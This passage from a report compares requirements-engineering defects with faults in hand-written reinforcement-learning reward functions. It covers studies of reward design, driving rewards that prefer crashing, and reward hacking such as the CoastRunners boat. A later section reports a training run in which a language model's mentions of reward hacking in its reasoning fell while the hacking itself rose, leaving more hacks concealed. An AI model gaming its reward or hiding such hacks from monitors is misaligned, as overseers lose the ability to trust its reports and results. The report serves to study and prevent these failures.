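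The reviewers' guide draws on 15 basic security requirements published by OWASP, an online community that works on web application security. Software first picks out keywords in a feature's description. If a customer wants to "export" personal information, for example, the verb signals confidentiality, which is the subject of five of the 15 requirements. The reviewer then gets a form listing those five and has to mark any that the specification leaves out. One requires sessions to be unique to each individual, so a reviewer who finds nothing about this in the specification has found an omission.

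For the other classes, the guide only turns the definition of the defect into a question, such as whether any statement allows multiple interpretations.

In the last of three trials, 11 undergraduates used this guide and 11 used a rival method based on perspectives, including that of an attacker who tries to break into the system. The individual results give these detection rates:

| Class of defect | Guide | Rival method |
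| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | 75% | 32% |
| Inconsistency | 64% | 57% |
| Incorrect statement | 50% | 32% |
| Ambiguity | 41% | 30% |

Villamizar and colleagues report a starker contrast. By their figures, participants using the guide found 92.4% of omissions, 45.2% of ambiguities and 42.6% of incorrect statements, while those using the rival method found 32.2%, 29.5% and 31%. However, the guide's figures combine all three trials, and only the third included the rival method. Their participant-by-participant results also give about 87% for omissions over the three trials, not 92.4%. Comparing the methods within the third trial is fairer, and the gap there is still by far the largest for omissions.

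The guide seems to help because readers only have to check whether a requirement is there, instead of having to think of it themselves. But having a list is not enough. The students who used the rival method also had the 15 OWASP requirements, and in the first two trials, a control group with those requirements and no other method found 23% of the omissions. The guide narrowed the list to the items relevant to each feature, and the form made the reviewer deal with them one at a time.

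The experiment also favored the guide, because both requirements missing from the example specification that Villamizar and colleagues print, which they used in the trials, come from the guide's own list. The guide would not have helped reviewers notice a missing requirement that OWASP had not thought of. Such lists exist for web security because the same weaknesses recur across applications. The designer of the lava robot would have needed a list of terrains that included lava, and somebody who could write that list would probably not have forgotten lava.

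### Reading past an ambiguity

Ambiguities are hard to find because a reader who settles on one meaning usually does not notice that there were others, and so thinks she understands the document. Tjong, Hartley and Berry call this subconscious disambiguation in *Extended Disambiguation Rules for Requirements Specifications*.

Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, use an example from Parnas, Asmis and Madey in which a system must shut off a tank's pumps if the water level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level varies continually, so this could refer to the mean level over the four seconds, the median, the root mean square (an average that gives more weight to high values) or the minimum. The software engineers assumed the minimum without realising they had made an assumption. On their reading, a single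 dip below 100 metres restarts the count, so large, rapid waves can keep the pumps running even when the water is dangerously high. In many other branches of engineering, the root mean square would be the standard interpretation.

Kamsties and colleagues think it does little good to ask reviewers whether a requirement is ambiguous. Translating the document into a formal language, in which every statement has exactly one meaning, may not help either. The translator has to choose a meaning, may do so without noticing, and can turn an ambiguous requirement into one that is unambiguously wrong. The client may not read the formal language well enough to object.

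Finding most ambiguities in requirements takes knowledge of the subject rather than of grammar. In one document, Kamsties and colleagues count 54 ambiguities that a reader could see only with knowledge of the project or of the other requirements, and four that were purely linguistic. They suggest that a reviewer take each requirement in turn, list the others that affect it, and describe each relation, such as "A constrains B". If the reviewer cannot tell which requirement another one refers to, or how the two are related, the requirement may be ambiguous.

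They try this on a safety system for nuclear power plants. One requirement lets an operator block the system's actions by pushing a button, and another permits a "manual block" only while the pressure is below a threshold. Each sentence seems clear until the reviewer has to write down how the second constrains the first. The second might limit when the operator may push the button, or how long the block can last. The two readings give different results if the operator pushes the button at low pressure and the pressure then rises above the threshold.

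In experiments with German students, teams of three who spent four and a half hours in total found 18% of the ambiguities with a general version of the technique, and 25% with a version tailored to the kind of system. Students who built a formal model from the same document noticed only 9%. Kamsties and colleagues are not too worried about the missed ambiguities, because the students in the modelling experiment interpreted 72% of the ambiguities correctly. This is reassuring about the typical ambiguity, but not about the water tank, where the engineers' shared background led them to the same wrong reading.

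Writers can also avoid some ambiguities in advance by following rules from Tjong and colleagues, who based them on confusions they had seen in real specifications. One rule is to avoid plural subjects, because "All persons in the room lift a table" might involve one table or many. Another is to avoid "unless", which an occasional reader takes to mean "if and only if not". The slash is also a problem, since some people think it means "and" and others "or".

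### Automatic checks of wording

Rules about words are easy to automate. *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells* (Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool that highlights suspicious phrases the way a spell checker does. It looks for eight warning signs taken from an international standard for requirements, some by searching for words from a list and others by analysing the grammar.

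The researchers ran the tool on documents from the car maker Daimler, the chemical company Wacker, the software company TechDivision and a university course. Precision is the share of the tool's warnings that were correct, and recall is the share of the real instances it found.

| Warning sign | Example | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subjective language | "simple" maintenance | 96% | 86% for the first four signs together |
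| Vague adverb or adjective | quality is "too low" | 70–81% | |
| Loophole | "as far as possible" | 70–81% | |
| Untestable term | "sufficient" accuracy | 70–81% | |
| Comparative | "more exact" information | about 50% | 95% |
| Superlative | the "highest" resolution | about 50% | 50% |
| Negative statement | must "not" sign users off | 25–33% | 84% |
| Vague pronoun | "which", with two possible referents | 25–33% | 92% |

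The tool's precision averaged 59% and its recall 82%. The recall for superlatives means little, because the sample contained only four of them. Many false alarms came from conditions. A requirement that one system be faster than another is hard to test, but there is nothing wrong with specifying what happens if a response takes more than one second. The documents were largely in German, where gender and case often make clear what a pronoun refers to, so many of the pronouns the tool flagged were not vague.

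These figures measure whether a phrase fits the definition of a warning sign, not whether it matters. Femmer and colleagues investigated whether warnings matter by showing 20 of them to practitioners at TechDivision, who considered 65% relevant, had been unaware of 45%, and would act on half. One warning concerned a request to display some checkboxes "more clearly". The practitioners said no developer could implement this properly, and they remembered long discussions about similar requests.

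Femmer and colleagues also compared the tool's warnings with 381 defects from students' manual reviews. The tool had flagged sentences that were hard to understand, wording that left it unclear whether a requirement was binding, and qualities that nobody could measure. It missed the rest, and they conclude that such a tool can only supplement a review. For example, it cannot detect that a whole requirement is missing. In the water-tank requirement, the dangerous phrase is "water level", which looks precise. The tool would probably flag "more than" instead, but a reviewer would be right to dismiss that warning because the comparison is with a fixed number of seconds.

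The tool is therefore mostly better at finding the less harmful defects. At Bosch, engineers usually understood requirements correctly despite defects in the wording. A check that takes seconds can still be worth running, if only so that reviewers don't spend their two hours on vague adjectives.

A language model could propose several meanings for the same requirement without relying on lists of words. But it would have to detect an ambiguity that the engineers missed, and a model that had learned the conventions of software engineers might also interpret the requirement as referring to the minimum water level.

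### Asking the people who know

A reviewer who suspects an ambiguity still doesn't know which meaning is right. Tjong and colleagues stress that only a person with a stake in the system can explain what an ambiguous requirement was supposed to mean. In one of their examples, users must log in with "some form of unique identification (e.g. username and password)". This could mean that a username and password are compulsory, or that any unique identification will do. Either meaning can be rewritten as a clear, testable requirement, and nothing in the original sentence favours one over the other.

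According to Kamsties and colleagues, the most effective way to find ambiguities is to give the requirements to several stakeholders, ask each for an interpretation and compare the answers. This avoids the problem of subconscious disambiguation, because the comparison can reveal an ambiguity even when each person is certain of their own interpretation. The method takes so much of people's time that Kamsties and colleagues consider it practical only for small sets of requirements. It would have failed for the water tank if everyone asked had been a software engineer.

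Much of what a reviewer needs is tacit knowledge, which people have but do not think to mention. TechDivision's practitioners knew what "their" referred to in a request that had puzzled the researchers, so they saw nothing to explain. If asked in an interview, such people will probably say the document is clear.

The reading experiments did not involve interviews, but they suggest which questions might work better in them. Checklists of general questions were no better than ad hoc reading, and a question such as whether anything is ambiguous is easy to answer with "no". Readers did better when they had to produce something specific, such as a test, a relation between two requirements or a mark in a row. In an interview, the equivalent would be to describe a particular situation and ask what the system should do. For example, the interviewer could ask "What should the pumps do if waves carry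 the level above and below 100 metres every second?", which requires a more specific answer than "Is this requirement clear?"

Omissions are harder to find because the interviewer has to think of the missing situation. Some situations are common enough to ask about every time. For example, Porter and Votta's checklist includes input that arrives faster than the system can process it, which is close to Bell and Thayer's example of unusual inputs that overwhelm a system. The interviewer can also ask about whatever the document does not list. An interviewer who had never thought of lava could still have asked the designer what the robot should do on ground that was neither dirt nor grass.

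## How hand-written reward functions go wrong

Researchers have counted defects in requirements since the 1970s, but they have seldom watched people write reward functions. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) is an exception. It reports an experiment in which 30 people trained in reinforcement learning (the usual method for teaching an agent to maximise a reward) each had an hour to set up an agent for a simple task. Just over half wrote a reward function that made the wrong behaviour optimal in some versions of the task.

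### An hour with Hungry Thirsty

The participants came from four American universities, and most were doctoral students. Their task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. In each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go back to the water. The agent is hungry whenever it didn't eat in the previous step, and the aim is to spend as few steps hungry as possible.

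Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. These numbers were the reward function. A correct one follows directly from the aim: 1 for a step without hunger and 0 for any other. Booth and colleagues report that every algorithm on offer could learn from this reward, but 97% of participants added something to guide the agent along the way. A participant known as P23 wrote the following:

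| State of the agent | Correct reward | P23's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The half point for being hungry but not thirsty is presumably there because the agent must drink before it can eat. But by a rough calculation, an agent can collect a little under 0.5 per step by staying at the water and drinking. The intended behaviour is to walk to the food, eat until thirsty and walk back. On the smaller of the experiment's two grids, this earns about 0.6 per step when the food is three steps from the water, the shortest possible distance. When the food is nine steps away, the agent gets thirsty before it arrives on about 60% of trips and the intended behaviour earns only about 0.4, so the highest-scoring plan is to stay at the water and never eat.

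Booth and colleagues computed the best behaviour under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well at the real task as the best behaviour under the correct reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 (47%) passed. The positions changed at random whenever a participant trained a new agent, and participants tried only about four different rewards each. Someone could easily finish without seeing their final reward in a hard layout, just as the designer of the lava robot could test it on many sites without lava.

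Participants spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked, and 83% described ranking the four states from best to worst and choosing numbers to match. P25 reasoned this way and submitted a reward that would have the agent drink forever. But a learning algorithm adds up rewards over the whole run, so a small reward that the agent can collect at every step may be worth more than a large one at the end of a long walk. Only 30% of participants mentioned anything like this. One of them, P23, remarked that the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". P23's reward still has this fault, so knowing about accumulation evidently doesn't guarantee getting the numbers right.

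We shouldn't assume that professionals get half of their rewards wrong. Most of the participants were students who had an hour to spend on a toy problem, and they could win $10 if their agent was among the ten with the best cumulative performance. The bonus favoured a reward that sped up learning, even if the behaviour it rated highest was wrong. In other ways the task was too easy, because participants knew exactly what the agent was supposed to achieve and couldn't forget a feature when they had only four boxes to fill in. Their invalid rewards were therefore errors in what they wrote, and the experiment cannot show how often designers leave things out.

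In a 2025 talk, *On Specification Data*, Booth drew the same conclusion about experts and extended it to non-experts. Developers often learn a reward function from non-experts by asking them to compare examples of behaviour, and Booth argued that the standard method misrepresents how people express preferences. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give a possible reason. People often choose something for what it leads to. Someone who dislikes vegetables may eat them for their health, and a method that ignores this will infer that they like vegetables. P23 similarly treated something useful as valuable in itself by giving half a point for not being thirsty.

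### Rewards that prefer a crash

Published reward functions have similar faults, though their designers had far more than an hour to write them. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars and examined 10 in detail, mostly by writing to the authors. They compared the scores for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but the crash scored higher in seven of the nine papers that gave enough information to compute both scores.

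A designer can easily write a reward function that accidentally favours crashing over staying parked. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip and loses 3 points for a collision. Crashing halfway earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, while staying parked earns 0.

A larger penalty fixes the ranking but may still be far too small. To find out, Knox and colleagues ask what chance of success p would make driving exactly as good as staying parked:

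G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash),

where G is the total reward for a drive. With a penalty of 50, the crash scores 5 − 50 = −45 and a successful trip 10, so p is about 82%. That means 4.5 successful trips for each crash, or one crash every 50 km. In this simple case, the penalty is just the number of kilometres between crashes that the reward would accept.

Even the strictest of the nine published driving rewards would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety hardly matters. Nearly all of the papers used discounting in training, which makes later rewards count for less, and the calculation leaves it out. But no plausible adjustment seems likely to eliminate a difference that large.

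Presumably none of the authors wanted cars that crash this often. But a designer has a practical reason to keep the crash penalty low. An agent still learning to drive will crash constantly, and if the penalty is high, it may correctly learn that it isn't yet good enough to drive, stop moving and never improve. The penalty therefore has to reflect how bad a crash is and also keep the agent practising. If we read it as evidence of what the designer wants, we should remember that the designer may have chosen the number to keep the agent practising.

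Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, checked the result and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. This probably explains why Knox and colleagues' review found no spectacular failures in the agents' behaviour, since a designer would notice those and tune them away. Trial and error gives much less protection in conditions the designer never tried. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later survey of driving, found that researchers pay too little attention to designing the reward, and stressed that good driving depends on the region, the weather and the type of road.

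### The defect classes applied to rewards

The boat race at the start of this report is the best-known case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a written objective in a way that defeats its purpose. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a game that awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. The researchers' domain assumption was false, and nobody could have discovered this from the scoring rule without also knowing where the targets were.

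In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks and trained agents of different sizes on them. In one task, the agent controls some of the cars joining a motorway, and the aim is to keep the average journey short. The proxy rewards a high average speed instead. Small neural networks learned to merge with little disturbance to other traffic. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

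None of these papers uses the classes from requirements engineering, but most of their examples can be sorted into them:

| Defect | Example in a reward function | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | A reward for pandemic policy counts health and the economy but leaves out political cost | Imposes restrictions before the public sees signs of infection |
| Incorrect statement | P23's reward gives half a point for being hungry but not thirsty | Stays at the water and never eats |
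| Ambiguity | The designer takes "less congestion" to mean a higher average speed, when the aim was shorter journeys | Stops cars from joining the motorway |
| Inconsistency | A racing car should take the best line but also earns reward for staying in the middle of the track | Stays near the middle and misses the best line |
| False domain assumption | The designers assume that points for hitting targets reflect racing | Circles in a lagoon |

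Ambiguity and inconsistency look different in a reward function than in a requirements document. A reward function returns one number for each situation, so its code is not ambiguous. The goal was ambiguous, and the designer settled on one meaning while writing the code, perhaps without noticing, like the engineers who took "water level" to mean the minimum. Someone who reads only the code cannot tell that there was a choice. Descriptions of rewards, however, can still be ambiguous. Knox and colleagues closely studied ten driving papers, and only one fully described its reward, its discounting, the conditions that end a drive and the length of a time step.

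Inconsistency is even harder to notice. At Bosch, testing eventually exposed conflicts between requirements, but a reward function just adds its conflicting terms together. Some behaviour always has the highest total, so nothing fails, and the weights determine which term is sacrificed in favour of the other, whether or not the designer thought about it.

Pan and colleagues use a different classification. In *misweighting*, the proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an *ontological* error, it uses a different measure of the same concept, such as speed instead of journey time. In a *scope* error, it measures the right thing over too small an area, such as traffic only near the junction.

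Misweighting corresponds fairly well to an incorrect statement. The other two types, scope and ontological errors, don't each match a single requirements class. A scope error that leaves out part of the road is an omission, but it does harm only if traffic elsewhere changes, so it is also a false domain assumption. Pan and colleagues also classify the missing political cost as an ontological error, though it is plainly an omission. The engineers who classified the Bosch defects had the same difficulty, which seems inherent in the subject.

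Their scheme partly separates out the harmful cases. Three of the four ontological errors led to worse results on the intended reward, as did the one scope error, but only one of the four misweightings did. This might suggest that measuring the right things matters more than weighting them precisely. But there are only nine examples, all made up by the researchers, so we can't infer from them how common or how harmful each type is in practice.

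### Faults that requirements do not have

Some faults arise because designers use a reward function to help the agent learn as well as to specify its goal. The most common is the hint, a reward for behaviour that usually leads to success. Thirteen of the 19 driving papers contained hints, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. Each is reasonable most of the time, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving erratically.

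Over-detailed requirements are a mild version of this problem. They only restrict the developer, whereas the agent receives reward every time it does what a hint encourages.

Marklund and colleagues give an example in which a small mistake in the reward function leads to the worst possible result. An agent waits in an ordinary state until it can move to an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point. From there it can reach a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the ordinary state. Suppose the goal is worth 20 points and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. Each cycle then earns 19 points in about 102 steps, or 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer wants to encourage the agent and gives it 1 point in the intermediate state instead of taking 1 away. Under this reward, the cycle earns 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore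 stays there, losing a point at every step under the intended reward.

Hungry Thirsty has the same structure, with water as the intermediate state and food as the goal. Reinforcement learning researchers have found ways to add hints that provably leave the best behaviour unchanged. Eight of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely contained hints, and none of the eight discussed such a guarantee.

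Repetition is another fault that matters more in a reward function than in a list of requirements. A system that meets a requirement also meets any repeat of it, but a repeated reward is counted twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward function with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, both of which include the damage to the car. Deleting either penalty would leave something out, because only the first covers injuries and only the second covers ordinary wear.

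A designer can also fit a reward to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task with a single algorithm at several discount factors, which set how much weight future rewards get. The ranking of rewards at one discount factor barely predicted the ranking at another. The rankings at 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With one reward, the agent was not hungry for about 13,000 of 400,000 training steps at 0.99 and about 94,000 at 0.8.

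The participants' rewards had the same problem. Booth and colleagues used standard versions of three algorithms to retest the rewards of the 22 people who had tried several and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had submitted a reward that another of their own attempts clearly beat under at least one algorithm. With P20's final reward, the agent was free of hunger for about 1,000 of a million steps, compared with 138,000 for a reward P20 had rejected.

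This is a fairly low bar for calling a reward overfitted, since most people had several other attempts and any one of them could win under any of the three algorithms. Overfitting in this sense shows that the numbers in a reward partly depend on the algorithm, whereas a client would not normally change a requirement because a different programmer was going to read it. It doesn't show that people chose badly for the algorithm they were using.

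Training can also affect what an agent writes about its own behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a language model's written reasoning. Words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the total number of hacks rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

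Google's first run, which did not produce a model for release, exposed the model's reasoning to the training signal. In effect, this discouraged the model from writing about hacks without discouraging the hacking itself. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the training signal, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the training pressure caused the model to mention hacks less in the first run. A defect in a requirements document leaves other evidence intact, but this defect also made the model's reasoning less useful for finding out what had gone wrong.

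### Errors that do no harm

Four of the nine faulty rewards that Pan and colleagues wrote did not lead to worse results as networks grew, although one of the four eventually did with longer training. In a game where the player flies a plane over a river, they rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, when the real aim was a high score. Larger networks shot less but survived much longer, and they scored well because the game gives points for passing checkpoints. The reward and the score therefore rose together, even though they measured quite different things.

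Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact condition for when such a mismatch could do harm. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J(π) > J(π′) by the proxy, but J(π) < J(π′) by the intended reward,

where J is the expected total reward. In other words, some change of behaviour would improve the proxy score and make the real result worse. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy score can never do damage.

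They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the owner leaves only the kitchen out of the reward, the proxy is not hackable. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but a set of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is never worth less to the owner than one that scores lower. If the owner leaves out the bedroom as well, the robot scores higher for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the latter. In this example, omissions don't make the proxy hackable as long as the omitted rooms are together worth no more than any single room the reward includes.

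Wrong weights can be harmless for similar reasons. Suppose the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, with the kitchen worth the most, and the owner gives each a weight of 1. The proxy never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy favours cleaning the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, over cleaning the kitchen alone.

These examples depend on the robot having only a few options. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can follow any policy, including ones that choose at random with any probabilities, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does or one of the two rewards scores every policy the same. Random choice lets the agent shift its behaviour by tiny amounts in any direction, and except in those two cases, some small shift will raise one reward and lower the other.

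Almost every proxy is therefore hackable in principle, and the definition doesn't specify how likely an agent is to find the harmful change or how bad it would be. The definition is still useful for showing that a defect depends on the setting. The lava robot's proxy is not hackable on a site without lava, but adding two cells of lava to the direct route makes it hackable, even though the reward stays the same.

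Whether an error does harm also depends on how the agent learns. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient methods, which are the usual way to train language models on a reward. Such a method raises the probability of outputs that score above the model's current average and lowers the probability of those below it. In the simplest version of their model, the push on an output y at any moment is

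π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the average reward.

Two kinds of error in a proxy reward are mostly harmless. If an output's true reward is below average, it usually matters little whether the proxy scores it slightly or far below average, since the model will move away from it either way. Errors about very improbable outputs also matter little, because training pushes on each output in proportion to its probability. This second guarantee weakens quickly as training gets longer, so it would be unwise to rely on it for a rare but disastrous action.

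More surprisingly, an error in the reward can help training. Suppose a model gives a bad answer 69% of the time, a mediocre one 30% and the best one 1%, and that their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.16. Training pushes the model towards each answer by the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This push is 0.3 × 0.34, or about 0.10, for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.84, or about 0.008, for the best one. The model therefore moves mainly towards mediocre answers, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay near them for an arbitrarily long time. If the proxy reward wrongly gives mediocre answers 0, the average drops to 0.01, the push towards them becomes slightly negative, and the best answer becomes more likely from the start.

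The proofs cover a simplified model with a single question and exact calculations instead of samples, though experiments with real language models partly support them. Measures of reward quality that accounted for which errors do harm usually predicted training results better than simple accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. Shang and colleagues also found that partial credit can hold a model back if the model starts out much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones. A designer who knows this might give partly correct answers no reward, and someone reading the reward function later could easily conclude that the designer saw no value in them.

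## Checking and repairing a reward function

Designers who rely on trial and error miss any fault that doesn't show up in the runs they watch. Researchers have proposed more systematic methods. Some derive the reward from a list of goals, while others test or repair an existing reward.

### Deriving the reward from stated goals

Requirements engineers often split a broad goal into smaller ones until they can measure each one. *GO4RES* (Chan, Zilberman and Cheng, 2026) applies this method to reward functions. In its main example, a rover learns to park itself, and the developer splits the goal "park rover autonomously" into four subgoals and gives each a weight.

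| Subgoal | Weight | What the rover measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Park in an open spot | 1 | Angle to the painted lines, distance from the target position |
| Avoid collisions | 3 | Distance to objects by lidar and radar, pressure on the bumper |
| Finish quickly | 1 | Time since the start |
| Find a spot with room for handicapped parking | 0.5 | Number of vehicles near the spot |

A utility function turns each measurement into a number between 0 and 1. Software then works through the tree of goals and computes a weighted sum of these numbers, dividing each of the four weights by their total of 5.5. Avoiding collisions therefore makes up 55% of the result, split equally between distance and bumper pressure. The rover treats the result as a penalty to minimise, so the software subtracts from 1 any value the rover should maximise. For example, its distance d from an object becomes 1 − d.

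A developer can trace every term back to a goal and change priorities without editing code. But a tidy tree can still produce a wrong formula, and this one seems to. The term for distance is

min(0.3 × (1 − lidar distance), 1 × (1 − radar distance)).

Lidar covers the rover's surroundings and radar covers what is in front. Suppose the rover passes close to a pillar at its side, with nothing ahead, so the lidar distance is 0.1 and the radar distance is 1. The lidar penalty is then 0.27 and the radar penalty is 0. The formula takes the smaller one, so passing close to the pillar receives no penalty. Chan and colleagues chose the minimum because they cared about the nearest object. But the nearest object has the smallest distance and the largest penalty, so the formula should take the maximum. The weight of 0.3 is also supposed to express low trust in the lidar, for example in fog, but it shrinks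 the lidar's penalty and so makes the formula more likely to select it.

The tree at least made this slip easy to find, because the label "MIN" is right beside the goal it is meant to serve. The evidence for the method is this demonstration and a second one, which rebuilds the reward function engineers used to evolve an antenna for a NASA mission. Chan and colleagues report no results from a trained rover and no test with developers. They say a domain expert still has to identify the goals and choose the weights.

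*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives a procedure for those choices. The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters. Avoiding traffic and avoiding construction, for example, are both ways of saving time. This should keep designers from mistakenly rewarding some hints as if they were goals. The designer then finds measurable "outcome variables", such as trip length in seconds, for each fundamental objective.

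The second step removes redundant variables. The designer draws a graph of which variables cause which and assigns each a cost, such as the cost of measuring it. A variable is covered if the designer selects it or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose fuel and tolls determine the total expense of a trip, and measuring each costs 1 while measuring the total directly costs 3. The lowest-cost cover is then fuel and tolls. A standard network-flow algorithm finds the lowest-cost cover for any such graph, which should help with double counting, such as the two penalties for the same damage to a car. But the result depends on the graph being correct. If drivers also pay for parking and the designer left it out, the algorithm will still treat fuel and tolls as a complete cover. Replacing an outcome with its causes also brings back some of the risk of rewarding means as if they were ends.

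In the third step, the designer answers questions about invented trips. Suppose only time and money matter, and a minute is worth between nothing and $1. The first question might be whether the designer would pay $5 to save ten minutes. If so, a minute is worth at least 50 cents, and the next question can be about 75 cents. Seven questions are enough to narrow the value to within a cent. With n variables, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where κ is n times the size of the initial range divided by the permitted error. Greater precision therefore requires few extra questions.

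Each question splits the range that remains, so the designer's answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means the method cannot detect mistakes. If the designer wrongly refuses to pay the $5, every later question will concern values below 50 cents, and no answer will reveal that the right value was higher.

Shi and Knox report no experiments. One of their examples shows how a measurement can fail. They suggest using a car's peak acceleration or jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes, to capture the objective of minimising collisions. A heavy car that hits a pedestrian may slow only slightly, so it could score better than a car that brakes hard and misses. Questions about how to weigh acceleration against time would not reveal this problem.

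### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

A designer who already has a reward function can check whether it ranks behaviour the way a person would. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones by their total reward, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

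(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for opposite rankings.

In one example, a successful drive scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Driving with a 10% chance of crashing scores 9 − 5 = 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rank them the other way. That puts one of the six pairs in the wrong order, and the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

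The result depends heavily on which cases the person ranks. Without the risky driver, the two rankings agree on all three remaining pairs, so the coefficient is 1. It is also 1 if the risky driver crashes 20% of the time, because its average score is then −2 and the reward function rightly ranks it below staying parked. To find the fault, someone has to include a driver that crashes rarely enough for the reward function to rank it above staying parked, but too often for a person to do the same.

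Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that show very different behaviour. In Hungry Thirsty, the small grid task for which many trained participants had written faulty rewards, they found that coefficients based on 12 trajectories closely matched those based on 1,200. A driving task would presumably need more than 12 trajectories.

Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners also chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, to test whether the coefficient made the choice easier and helped them pick better rewards. All of them could consult an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. With no other help, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. They did so 93% of the time with the coefficient, and 95% when they also had a chart of the two rankings. However, the "expert" was the task's own measure of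 success, so the coefficient came close to giving participants the right answer. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes and take time to produce.

Choosing between two rewards is also easier than writing one. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), practitioners tuned rewards by hand. Those who used the coefficient produced agents that succeeded more often and reported a 30% lower mental workload than those who didn't, but they still revised their designs about 40 times.

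The coefficient can also evaluate methods that write reward functions automatically. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses it to test EARS, which is similar to Shi and Knox's framework but automates much of it with language models. One model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. They discuss the task, write a small set of features as code, and estimate the range of values each feature could take. EARS then generates trajectories by picking random values in those ranges, and collects judgments of which of two trajectories is better. One pair might be a strict lockdown with few critical patients and a milder lockdown with more. EARS picks the pairs on which the reward functions consistent with earlier judgments disagree most, and calculates the feature weights from 1,000 to 2,000 judgments. Nobody has to run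 an agent, which helps where trial runs are dangerous or expensive.

The tests used simulations of a pandemic, insulin treatment and motorway traffic, and no people answered the questions. In the most realistic version, a language model answered them after reading a description of what a stakeholder wanted. For comparison, the researchers gave a model the same description and asked it to write the reward function directly. On the insulin task that prioritised health, EARS reached a coefficient of 0.85 and the direct method 0.27. A much more detailed description, written by a model that had seen the reference reward's code, did not help the direct method, which scored 0.21 to EARS's 0.84. So a reward function can be badly wrong even when its author has an accurate description. However, EARS did worse than the direct method on one traffic task.

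Other tests used a reference reward function to supply the answers, and their results deserve less weight. The reference function could not score made-up trajectories, so the researchers fitted a substitute to the same 500 trajectories on which they later graded EARS.

### Searching for environments that reveal a fault

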